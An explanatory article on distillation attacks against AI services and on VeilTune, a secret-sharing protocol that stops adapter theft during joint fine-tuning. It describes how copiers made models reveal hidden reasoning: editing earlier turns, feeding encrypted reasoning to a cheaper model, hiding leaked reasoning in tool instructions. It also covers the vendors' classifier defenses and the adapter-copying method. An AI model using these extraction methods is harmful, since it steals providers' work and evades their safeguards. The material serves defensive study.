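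The agencies recommend that American companies monitor accounts for unusual volume, share information with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. Targeting only suspects would spare most honest customers. But Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that subtle changes may do little lasting harm to a copy, and the agencies report that the Chinese companies check answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

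### Guarding the hidden reasoning

Copiers have also tried to make models repeat their hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began by early July 2026, in which the operators manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced this reasoning. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases.

Another method exploits the encrypted reasoning that some services return with each answer. The customer can't read it, but Javaheri and colleagues describe an attack that passes the encrypted text to a cheaper model from the same company, which writes out the reasoning word for word.

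In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that this figure measures the number of reasoning tokens extracted. It excludes ordinary answers, which copiers can still train on, and presumably also misses any extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise.

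*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the Chinese journalist 许 (Xu), describes the methods in more detail. New accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation with certain models, which copiers had done to extract the reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage classifier blocks requests such as those to translate earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic also restricts accounts that keep making such requests and charges them for the blocked ones.

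Anthropic says that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. If honest customers sent 10 million requests a day, nearly 10,000 of those could still be wrongly blocked. Some developers also had to change their software. Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away copiers, who are paying customers.

To show why the reasoning is worth protecting, Anthropic trained models on traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A model trained on full traces solved 80.4% of the problems, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. This gap supports hiding the traces, but the model trained on summaries is still very capable. Further reinforcement learning might also narrow the gap, as it did in Javaheri and colleagues' tests.

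OpenAI reported a similar improvement in its internal tests. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Copiers had hidden leaked reasoning in the instructions that a model sends to outside software, so OpenAI now scans those instructions. It also drops the stored reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. The 0.2% covers only the attacks that OpenAI tried, and copiers may find others.

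### Theft during joint fine-tuning

An outsider can also copy a model while helping to train it. Suppose a company wants to improve its LoRA adapter for medical text using a hospital's notes, but neither will show the other what it owns. Cryptographic protocols let them train the adapter together anyway, but Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *VeilTune* that three existing protocols protect the notes but not the adapter.

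These protocols reveal some intermediate results to the hospital. SAP reveals hidden representations, which are the model's internal features for each input. PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning reveal only logits. The base model is public, so the hospital can attach an adapter of its own and train it until it produces the same results. If o(x) is the result that the protocol revealed for input x, and g(x; θ̂) is the result with the hospital's adapter θ̂, the hospital minimises

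Σ ‖g(x; θ̂) − o(x)‖², summed over the inputs x

One training step can be enough to copy the adapter because hidden representations can contain more numbers than the adapter does. Xie and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, which represents each token with 1,024 numbers. If the protocol reveals every token's representation, a batch of 32 film-review sentences averaging 17 tokens each gives about 557,000 numbers, compared with about 131,000 in the adapter.

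The table shows how often the copy agreed with the company's finished adapter after one step. The "local model" is a baseline that the hospital trains on its own examples without the protocol. In the last column, the hospital also adds 512 public sentences to the batch as extra queries.

| Task and protocol | Local model | Copy, 32 samples | Copy, with extra queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), SAP | 90.6% | 99.2% | Not needed |
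| Film reviews, PrivTuner | 90.6% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| Film reviews, SecP-Tuning | 88.1% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE), SAP | 72.4% | 93.0% | Not needed |
| Sentence pairs, PrivTuner | 72.4% | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SecP-Tuning | 72.0% | 69.1% | 82.9% |

The 99.2% is weaker evidence of theft than it looks, because the task was easy enough for the hospital to reach 90.6% by itself. The harder sentence-pair task gives better evidence. Xie and colleagues' main result for logits, about 94%, also depends on the extra queries. With only the original 32 samples, logits helped a little on film reviews but gave a worse result than the local model on sentence pairs.

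### Training on secret shares

VeilTune, the protocol that Xie and colleagues propose, never reveals to the hospital a value that depends on the adapter. It splits every such value into two shares, one for each party. To share the number 37, for example, a party could pick a random number between 0 and 99, say 82, and give the other party 55. The shares add up to 137, and dropping the hundreds leaves 37. Either share alone is a random number. VeilTune does the same with a range of 2⁶⁴ instead of 100.

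The two parties can add shared numbers without communicating, because each simply adds its own shares. Multiplying two shared numbers x and y takes more work. A dealer whom both parties trust first gives them shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c = ab. The parties then reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are random. Since

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

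each party can calculate its share of xy without learning x or y.

VeilTune runs the whole training step this way, including the gradients and the weight updates. At the end, the hospital sends its shares of the finished adapter to the company, which can then put the adapter together. The hospital never sees any of the adapter's outputs, so it can't use them to train a copy.

The main difficulty is that the parties have to round the result of each multiplication, and the efficient way of rounding shares occasionally produces an enormous error. VeilTune therefore checks for impossibly large gradients and cancels the steps where they occur, without either party learning which steps were cancelled. The table gives the results with 16 training examples per class on a fast local network.

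| Task | Tokens per example | Accuracy: ordinary → VeilTune | Steps cancelled | Time | Data sent per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 17 | 86.7% → 86.4% | About 10% | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB |
| News topics | 56 | 87.6% → 87.0% | 40% | 6.1 hours | 10.7 TB |
| Sentence pairs | 68 | 66.5% → 65.0% | 40% | 6.5 hours | 11.4 TB |
| Business reviews | 100 | 92.0% → 90.3% | Half | 11.8 hours | 20.5 TB |

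Accuracy fell only slightly. Without the cancellation, one run on sentence pairs ended at 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing. On film reviews, VeilTune was about 3.5 times as fast as SecP-Tuning (8.8 hours), although that figure comes from different hardware.

It is still very slow for 32 short sentences. On a slower network, more like a connection between two organisations, the film reviews took 27.7 hours and the business reviews more than five days. Clinical notes are often far longer, and current language models are many times larger than RoBERTa-large. The times also do not include the dealer's preparation.

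Xie and colleagues assume that both parties follow the protocol and that the dealer colludes with neither. They also exclude attacks on the finished adapter, which leaves both parties exposed after training. If the company sells access to the adapted model, the hospital can copy it through ordinary queries, as any other customer could. The company has the adapter's weights and the public base model, so it can run membership inference against the hospital's notes. To limit that risk, the parties would have to train with differential privacy, which would further reduce accuracy.
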